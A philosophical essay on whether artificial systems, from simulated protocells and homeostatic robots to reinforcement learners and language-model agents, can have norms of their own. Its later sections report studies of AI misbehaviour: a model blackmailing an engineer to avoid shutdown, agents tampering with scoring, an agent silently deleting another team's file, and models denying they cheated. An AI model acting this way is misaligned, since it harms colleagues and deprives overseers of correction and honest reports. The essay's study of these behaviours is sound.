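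A better reason to call the model's limit extrinsic is that the modellers stipulated the individual it applies to, even though the limit itself follows from the dynamics. A glider consists of separate cells, and its limit follows from how they depend on one another. The protocell has no such parts, because a single number represents its whole metabolism, and the modellers treat that number as a living individual. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that one self-sustaining reaction is arguably not enough to make a biological individual.

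### Establishing a norm and following it

So far, the protocell does nothing to obtain food. Its chemistry establishes a norm by determining which changes would save the cell. To follow that norm, the cell must act in ways that tend to bring those changes about. Barandiaran and Egbert take this distinction between establishing and following a norm from the philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem. They count behaviour as norm-following if its effect correlates positively with the normative field, which in this model means raising the food level when the cell is in a precarious state.

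They therefore let the protocell move through an environment where food is most concentrated at one point. In one version, it swims roughly as *E. coli* does. It keeps going straight while the food level seems to be rising, and turns in a random direction when the level seems to be falling. Its measurements contain random errors, so it sometimes goes the wrong way.

Barandiaran and Egbert show three typical journeys. One protocell starts in a precarious state, heads towards the food, turns away for a while and then reaches the viable region. It leaves that region once more before settling there. Another starts further away and dies, although it is moving in the right direction by the end. Failing to follow the norm is thus different from dying, since the first protocell survived despite its mistakes and the second died while doing what its norm required. This distinction avoids a problem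 with the 2009 definition of agency, which seemed to count behaviour as adaptive only if it helped.

In a simpler version, the protocell always moves straight towards the richest point, where the food level is 2. Where the food level is 1, this movement raises the level around the cell by about 0.14 per unit of time. That is enough to save a cell with [A] = 3, but a cell in the same place with [A] = 1.5 makes the same movements and dies. Barandiaran and Egbert call states like the second cell's futile, because the cell cannot save itself with its abilities and the available food.

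The protocells move identically because their behaviour depends on the food around them but not on the state of their metabolism, which is a weakness in the model. The equations for their movement do not contain [A], so even a dead protocell would keep moving towards food. In a bacterium, metabolism powers the swimming that finds food, whereas in the model the programmer has attached a separate food-seeking mechanism to a chemical reaction that needs food.

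Barandiaran and Egbert recognise much of this, and write that a system can follow a norm "blindly". The protocell does not register its own success or failure, and the modeller, not the protocell, calculates the normative field. They suggest making the protocell's movements depend on [A], so that a cell whose metabolism was running down would behave differently from a thriving one. Many species of bacteria steer in ways that depend on their metabolism. A protocell that did so would be much closer to normative self-evaluation, because it would be adjusting its behaviour to its own condition.

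### Robots that recover when their sensors are swapped

Ezequiel Di Paolo's homeostatic robots have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They detect departures from a limit and change themselves in response, but the limit is not their own. Di Paolo built the first of these simulated robots in 2000, using an idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Ashby thought that an animal adapts by reorganising itself when certain vital quantities leave their safe range, until they return.

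Each robot has two light sensors and two motors, connected by a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots both for approaching lights and for keeping their neurons' activity within certain bounds. If a neuron's activity goes outside these bounds, its connections change until the activity returns to them.

Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors. The experiment imitates one from 1962, in which a person gradually adapted to spectacles that distorted their vision. Di Paolo and Iizuka explain that in some of the robots, the swap destabilised the neurons' activity as well as disrupting the steering. The connections between the neurons changed until the activity was stable again, and by then the robots were again approaching lights. Nobody had programmed or selected them to recover from the swap. Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically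 Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, confirm that these robots had evolved only with normal vision.

In principle, a network could become stable again while its robot ignored the light. The recovery works because evolution had linked stable activity to approaching lights, so a network that regained stability also tended to make its robot approach lights again.

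Santos and colleagues evolved similar robots with three neurons, and also swapped the sensors during evolution, every 250 simulated seconds. At first, their best robot mostly turned on the spot after a swap. By the end, it could approach lights with its sensors either way round and switch between the two situations without its neurons leaving their bounds.

The experimenters set those bounds. In the version by Santos and colleagues, the connections change if a neuron's activity, measured from a baseline, goes below −2 or above 2. A neuron at 2.1 works as well as one at 1.9, and nothing in the robot would break down if it stayed there. Raising the limit to 3 would make the robot tolerate activity that previously made it reorganise. The robots were also selected according to an outside score. For the first half of each robot's life, Santos and colleagues rewarded it for failing when its sensors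 were swapped, to study how it adapted later.

These robots are therefore more like a thermostat than a bacterium, although they are far more inventive than a thermostat in how they return to the set range. Their behaviour is good evidence that a system can check its own state and find a new way to correct it when no programmer foresaw the problem, but not that the system's existence depends on that state.

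Just putting the source of a robot's goals inside it would not help either. Di Paolo and Iizuka demonstrate this with a simulated agent that can catch either circles or diamonds, depending on a signal. They first supplied the signal from outside, then added a small circuit that generated it from the circuit's own rhythm and the agent's sensor readings. The agent now switched between catching and avoiding the same shape, and an observer might have called it capricious. But they point out that the circuit could just as well be in another room, sending instructions by remote control, so it was part of the agent only because its designers said it was.

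They think it is better to let a preference arise from the organisation of the whole agent. In a second model, each neuron has two stable ranges, each linked to approaching a different type of light. The agent keeps approaching one type while its neurons stay in the corresponding range, and a large enough disturbance can move them into the other. The agent has no separate circuit for choosing. But the designers still chose the ranges and the two types of light, so this is a better model of how a preference might form than of where a norm might come from.

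### Habits that maintain themselves

Artificial agents that produce their own bodies have proved difficult to build, so some researchers have looked for self-maintaining organisation in behaviour instead. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks whether habits might be autonomous in this way, as well as the organisms that have them. For example, a violinist's playing maintains the skill and inclination to play.

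*Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* (Egbert, 2018) tests the idea on a simple simulated robot. Its controller records how the robot's sensor readings and motor activity change together. When the robot meets a similar situation again, the controller steers the motors towards repeating what they did before. Each record fades with time but grows stronger when the robot returns to that situation. A pattern of movement can therefore preserve itself if it keeps leading the robot back through the same situations. If something in the environment prevents that, the records fade and the habit disappears.

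Egbert applies the three conditions for agency from 2009 to these patterns, not to the robot's body. He argues that some of the patterns are autonomous individuals that can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. To examine what kind of adaptation this is, he compares it with two ways bacteria find food, only one of which depends on the state of their metabolism. The comparison matters because a habit that changed course when its own records were fading would be doing something that Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell could not.

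The programmer set how fast records fade and how much repetition strengthens them, but not which habits would form or what would destroy each one. What destroys a habit depends on how that habit, the robot's body and its surroundings fit together. This makes the habits better candidates for having norms of their own than the homeostatic robots, whose designers chose the safe range directly. Barandiaran and Rama's later *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* develops a general account along these lines, in which goals and errors depend on how an action contributes to maintaining an agent's whole organisation of sensing and moving.

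A self-maintaining habit can harm the robot that has it, just as smoking harms a smoker. For example, a habit could keep a robot circling a lamp while its battery runs down.

### Whether a simulated agent is really at risk

One might object that a simulated agent only represents being at risk, just as a simulated flood does not make the computer wet. When the protocell "dies", a number in the computer's memory becomes very small, and the computer keeps calculating with it as before. Di Paolo and Iizuka make a related distinction between a model, which helps to explain a phenomenon, and an instantiation, which is a real case of it. They say that neither of their own agents is an instantiation of autonomy.

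The objection is right about the protocell, whose [A] stands for a chemical that isn't there. The model is still useful because it shows that a system's dynamics can determine which changes are good for it and how large they need to be. The same kind of calculation could apply to a real cell.

But some things in a simulation do not stand for anything else. A program that adds two numbers really adds them. A replicator in the soup really copies its bytes, and if another program overwrites it, that string is gone. The replicator is still a weak example of autonomy, because it did not need to do anything to keep existing. The wheels and surroundings of Egbert's robot are only represented, but the records that make up its habits exist in the computer's memory and really fade if its activity does not renew them.

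A critic can reply that the records in the robot's memory fade only because a line of code reduces them. If the programmer deleted that line, every record would last indefinitely. An operator could also restore a lost habit from a saved copy of the robot's memory, so losing a habit is less final than a bacterium's death.

Even if someone else could undo the loss from a backup, it does not follow that no loss occurred. Biologists can freeze some bacteria and revive them years later, and these bacteria still need food once they are active. The point about the line of code is more difficult. It matters whether the line works as a law of the simulated world or as a judgement about the agent. A line that deleted the robot whenever it strayed too far from a light would impose the programmer's standard directly. The line that makes records fade applies to all of them equally, whatever the robot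 is doing, and the robot's activity determines which habits last.

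## Learning systems and language-model agents

Egbert's simulated robot strengthens whatever it happens to repeat, so its habits form without any measure of how well it is doing. Most machine learning relies on such a measure. A program adjusts itself in many small steps to score better, and its makers often cannot foresee the resulting behaviour. Rafiee and Sutton examine how far each of the main AI methods lets an agent judge itself. The table summarises their conclusions.

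| Method | Who checks success | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | People, through the labels they supply | Whoever chooses and labels the data |
| Symbolic planning | The program, but only whether a condition holds | Whoever states the goal |
| Feedback control | The controller, from moment to moment | Whoever sets the target |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent, over whole courses of action | Whoever designs the reward |
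| Intrinsic motivation | The agent, often from its own learning | Less fixed in advance, but still not the agent's own organisation |

### Heating a house by different methods

An engineer could build a heating controller by any of the first four methods. With supervised learning, she would collect records of past evenings, label each one "on" or "off", and adjust a network until its outputs matched her labels. Once installed, the network produces an output for each new evening but cannot check whether it is correct.

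A symbolic planner would start from a condition, such as a bedroom at 19 degrees by seven in the morning, and search for actions that achieve it. It can check whether the condition holds, but this check does not distinguish a room at 18.9 degrees from one at 5. A thermostat does better because it measures how far the room is from the target temperature, but only at the present moment.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. Suppose the engineer deducts 2 points for each hour of heating and 6 points if the bedroom is cold at seven:

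```
                5 to 6    6 to 7    at 7    total
heat early        −2        −2        0      −4
stay off           0         0       −6      −6
```

A thermostat with a low night-time target would not normally switch on at five in the morning. The reinforcement learner learns over many mornings that doing so brings more reward two hours later. Rafiee and Sutton consider this a significant step because the agent evaluates its actions by their consequences, including delayed ones.

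But if the engineer raises the penalty for heating to 4 points an hour, heating early scores −8 and staying off still scores −6. The agent will now learn to let the household wake up cold, although the house and the learning method are the same as before.

### Rewards for learning

Intrinsic motivation replaces the reward for a task with one that the agent computes from its own activity. A common choice is learning progress, the amount by which the agent's predictions have improved. If a robot's prediction error falls from 0.40 to 0.25 while it plays with a lever, its reward is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Suppose the same robot can also watch television static, which nobody can predict, or a blank wall, which is easy to predict:

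```
            error before    error after    progress
lever           0.40            0.25          0.15
static          0.50            0.50          0.00
wall            0.02            0.02          0.00
```

The robot will play with the lever until it has nothing more to learn from it. Its reward then drops to zero, and another activity becomes more rewarding. Nobody told it to study levers or when to stop, so in a sense it chooses its own activities, and its makers may be unable to predict them.

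A designer still chose the rule that turns learning into reward. Rewarding large errors, another simple way to encourage exploration, would keep the robot in front of the static permanently, and rewarding small errors would send it to the wall. The same robot with the same experiences would therefore prefer the lever, the static or the wall depending on a line of code, and its experiences provide no reason to choose one version of that line over another.

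Animals did not choose to be curious either, but the robot has no stake in the result of its learning. If it learned nothing for a year, its reward would stay at zero and it would otherwise be in the same condition. It would have a stake if it had to keep learning its way around a changing building to find parts to repair itself. Learning would then help maintain the robot, though its own norm would be to stay in existence, and learning progress would be a means to that.

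Other researchers let the agent's goals change with experience. In hindsight experience replay, a robot arm that reaches for a cup but touches the table learns as though the spot it touched had been its target. Over many misses, it learns to reach many different places. Rafiee and Sutton note that such methods expand what counts as an achievement. But a standard that every result can meet is a weak one, and after training a user still chooses where the arm should go. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no current method gives an agent norms that arise from its own organisation.

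### Whether a learner can have goals of its own

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that better learning methods will not change this. Organisms manufacture themselves, so each has a primary goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on existing. An algorithm receives its instructions, data, objective and even its computational environment from someone else. It may select among tasks without supervision, but always on behalf of a person or organisation. This is less obvious for language models only because their objective, finding patterns in enormous bodies of text to complete phrases, is so general. Jaeger concludes that algorithms only mimic agency, even when they control a robot.

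The point about self-manufacture restates the organisational view, and it applies well to present systems. Jaeger adds that engineers design computers to keep software and hardware as separate as possible, whereas in an organism the two are inseparable. This explains why a program's success normally makes no difference to the machine it runs on. The point about outside objectives is weaker, because a norm can originate outside an agent and still be the agent's own. It is also unclear that putting an algorithm in a robot could never help, because a self-repairing robot's program would maintain the hardware it ran on. Jaeger allows that radically new materials and architectures might produce artificial agents, so the disagreement may be about whether a self-repairing robot would still count as an algorithmic system.

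Jaeger also thinks that without agency a program cannot be generally intelligent, because it cannot use common sense or deal with ambiguous, ill-defined problems. Recent evidence counts against this claim. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects, which requires them to gather context and use tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent on average. A bacterium, which Jaeger counts as a natural agent, could do none of this work. Competence at open-ended work therefore seems largely separate from having norms of one's own.

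In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin takes a more favourable view of learning systems. He argues that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to look ahead may even act for reasons. The heating agent shows why this view is attractive. It switches on at five because doing so led to better totals on earlier mornings, and it will stop if that ceases to be true. So there is a good sense in which it acts for the sake of the result. This depends on the agent's own history, whereas the function of a heart, on the selection view, depends on the history of its ancestors.

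One could go further and claim that the goal is the learner's own. Failure does affect a reinforcement learner, since a low reward changes the connections in its network. A habit of heating early lasts only as long as it continues to bring enough reward, rather like the habits of Egbert's robot.

The heating agent differs from Egbert's robot in what makes a habit fade. In the robot, habits fade according to something like a law of the simulated world, whereas in the heating agent a habit fades because it does badly by the engineer's measure. The heating agent itself also persists no matter how many mornings it performs badly. Butlin seems right that a reinforcement learner acts for goals, but it does not seem to follow that success at those goals is a norm of the learner's own.

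van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also want to leave room for artificial agents, and so define agency without requiring life or consciousness. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on three things: what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and what those surroundings allow. Its actions and goals change these in turn.

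This nearly reverses Jaeger's verdicts. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but lack the autonomy of agents, because their reactions seem to depend on their kind rather than on anything they have learned as individuals. A machine could qualify in principle. The language models of 2024 did not, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that combining existing agent architectures with modules for carrying out tasks might help produce a machine that did. Like Boden's first aspect of autonomy, the account is good at identifying individuals whose past shapes their behaviour, but it does not settle whose standard they work to.

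### Language models that check their own work

Language models have gained a good deal of operational autonomy since then. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, install and test software, and troubleshoot problems on the screen. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of working speed, compared with 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The user still decides the task but has to direct fewer of the steps.

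Rafiee and Sutton hold that language models learn by imitating human text and cannot evaluate their own outputs without outsourcing the evaluation to external signals. A model that repairs a failed installation does not refute this, because the computer's error message is an external signal. An experiment at the AI company Anthropic is a better test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop the company's model, Claude, from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They had Claude write its own training examples, in which a user asks for advice about a difficult ethical situation. The main steps were these:

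1. Claude drafted a request for advice and then revised it.
2. Claude wrote a first answer, with instructions encouraging it to follow Anthropic's "constitution", a document about how Claude should behave.
3. Claude reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

A model trained on the finished examples misbehaved in about 1 per cent of the test dilemmas. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped revising the requests, the rate was 2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The rate was 19 per cent when they skipped rewriting the answers.

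Claude's review of its own drafts therefore made a large difference, and the dilemmas measured that difference without relying on Claude's opinion. Rafiee and Sutton could reply that the constitution is an external signal. But a student who marks her own essay with the teacher's marking scheme is still evaluating it, because she has to judge whether the essay meets the scheme's standard. In that sense, the claim that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs is no longer true, although someone else supplied the standard.

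Language models do not always evaluate outputs well. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training examples with a preference model, a program that scores answers, which resembled Claude itself. This worked worse than filtering out the examples in which the assistant misbehaved. They think that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in these situations. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), published in November, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that overrates its own work is still evaluating it, but may not revise it when it should.

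### Whether Claude has adopted its constitution

Anthropic wrote the constitution, but the standard it sets could still be Claude's own, just as a new doctor can make the hospital's hand-washing rule her own. Formosa and colleagues thought that AI systems cannot critically revise the values training imposes on them. This experiment provides no evidence against that view, because Claude revised its answers to fit the constitution but never revised the constitution.

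Some of the results suggest more than rote obedience. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test dilemmas and in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3 per cent. The advice examples, in which the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma, worked better still for their size. They matched the results of a set of dilemmas 28 times as large, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader audit. A system that had only memorised which actions to avoid would be unlikely to generalise so well.

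Before this training, however, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model had not made the standard its own. The standard may have belonged to a character the network was playing rather than to the network, which can play many others. If so, it is unclear whether we should assess the autonomy of the network or of the character. On the organisational view, neither is a good candidate, because misbehaving in a dilemma does not damage the network, and the character lasts as long as someone keeps prompting for it.

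### Cheating and blackmail

An agent that cheats is not doing what its user wanted, but it does not necessarily want something else. The security company Gray Swan tests for such cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that keeps score, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

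In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent succeeded by the instruction to free up space but failed by the standard that any colleague would have taken for granted. Both standards are imposed on the agent, so the case resembles a ring of cells whose answer is right for the majority task and wrong for the AND task. The agent departed from what its user wanted, but nothing suggests that it did so to follow a norm of its own.

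Tampering with a score is similar. The heating agent would also tamper with the counter that records its points if it could reach it, and it would still be following the engineer's measure, though in a way the engineer did not intend. One could test whether a cheating agent has some further aim by removing the score and seeing whether the behaviour continues, or by blocking one route to the result and seeing whether the agent finds another. Persistent cheating would show only that the agent had a goal. Showing that the agent's own organisation depended on reaching that goal would take a further argument.

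An agent's own account is weak evidence of whether it evaluates its conduct. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A model that denies cheating may not have registered what it did, or may have registered it and answered falsely. Only in the second case has it evaluated its own conduct, and the denial alone does not show which case applies.

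Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in safety training explains why Claude resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, although this behaviour looks more like a norm of the agent's own because it resembles an animal defending its life. In their view, the training had covered mostly conversations and very little use of software tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would. As evidence, they report that training a model on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. With a larger set that also included documents about the constitution, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

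A bacterium searches for food because it needs food. The model's apparent self-preservation seems to come from stories in its training data, which is a reason to doubt that it comes from a need to survive. The behaviour can still be harmful, since a blackmail letter does the same damage whatever produced it.

### An agent that reads its own records

Some designers have tried to build the missing capacities into language-model agents. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that runs for weeks and tracks its own condition. At every cycle, the program adds a summary of the agent's state to the language model's input. The summary includes the agent's recent success rate, its latest failures, its costs, and the health of the helper programs to which it delegates work. After each cycle, another component writes an account of what worked and what failed, which the agent can consult later.

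During 23 days with a single operator, the agent detected that its overall activity figures did not match the records of individual cycles, and wrote a report that correctly described the fault. When a helper that writes code kept failing, the agent compared the failures across several days and sorted them into three kinds. It also found that helpers could send it messages that appeared to come from the operator, a real security hole. No one had instructed it to look for any of these problems, so it did much more than compare a reading with a target. Its reliability is unknown, because Brady picked five episodes from 98 log entries that matched diagnostic keywords and did not audit how often the agent's diagnoses were right.

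The standards come from the operator, who writes the agent's lasting commitments. A scoring step then checks each action against a list of concerns. It multiplies the importance of each concern by how badly the action offends against it, and divides the total by the largest total possible. Brady works through an email that contains debugging information:

```
concern                     importance × severity
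no exposed credentials          5 × 0 =  0
no internal addresses           5 × 4 = 20
no details of the system        4 × 5 = 20
professional tone               3 × 4 = 12
suitable for the recipient      4 × 3 = 12
                                total = 64

score = 64 / 125 = 0.51
```

The part of the program that handles email rejects any email that scores 0.50 or higher, so it blocks this email. Elsewhere in the program the limit is 0.55, and the same score would require changes to the action instead of rejection. The agent can find out that an email failed the check, but the limit is a setting, like the temperature on a thermostat.

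Springdrift also has no stake in how well it performs. If one of its processes crashes, a supervising process restarts it, which looks a little like self-repair. But the restart does not depend on the process doing anything useful, and the agent's successes do not help keep the computer running. When the agent forgets, it only gives a stored fact less weight. By default, the weight halves every 30 days, so a fact with a confidence of 0.8 counts for 0.4 a month later, while the original record stays in the file. An operator could switch the agent off for a year and rebuild its state from those files. Brady compares it to a professional on retainer or a trained working animal, and does not present it as an autonomous agent.

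### Agents that pay their way

Money is one way to give a program something to lose. *Gaka-chu* (2022) describes a robot painter that began with a loan from human investors. Over six months in 2021 it painted four canvases, sold them at online auctions, bought more art supplies with the proceeds and repaid the loan. Unlike the hospital robot's activity, its painting therefore helped to pay for its further activity. But if it ran out of paint, it would only stop painting; its arm would not decay, and a new loan would start it again.

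Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), put the whole agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each agent is a short program that generates a branching picture from its "genes" and sells certificates of ownership for it. When it has earned enough, it can replicate. The designers point out that they no longer control the agents after release. At the time, there were 225 agents on a test network. The income pays for copies, not for the continued existence of the program that earned it. These agents are therefore closer to the replicators in the random soups than to a bacterium, which must eat to survive.

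Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, instead makes an agent pay to keep running. The agent is a small neural network on a test version of the Solana blockchain. A fixed formula derives its 416 weights from a secret key, and the blockchain rejects any step by a network with different weights. At each step, the blockchain program deducts 10,000 lamports, a small unit of Solana's currency, from the agent's account. If the account holds 10,000,000 lamports or less, the program refuses the step. Suzuki started one agent with 12,000,000 lamports, and after 168 steps it had 10,320,000 left, enough for another 32. A second agent, whose account Suzuki had drained below the minimum, could not continue.

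The operator funds this agent's account, and nothing the agent does can add money to it. Since only steps cost money, the agent can preserve its balance only by doing nothing, which is the opposite of a bacterium's situation.

In one version, Suzuki also gave the agent internal drives, with set points for energy, temperature, novelty and reserve. The program adds up the squared distances from these points, and when the total reaches 0.4 the agent "sleeps", which brings most of the values closer to their set points. But the "energy" it regulates is separate from the account balance, which determines whether the agent can continue. Similarly, the movements of Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell did not depend on the state of its metabolism.

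Suzuki proposes closing the gap by using the balance as the agent's energy, and leaves earning for later work. An agent with both would detect a shortage that threatened its continuation and could act to relieve it. Suzuki accepts that even the present requirement to pay is not the agent's own norm, because the agent would have to produce the organisation whose survival sets the norm, and a halting rule imposed from outside does not provide that. The secret key does not provide it either, because it identifies the agent as a serial number identifies a clock, without making the agent's processes depend on one another. If the balance check were removed from a copy of the program, the same network would compute the same outputs with an empty account.
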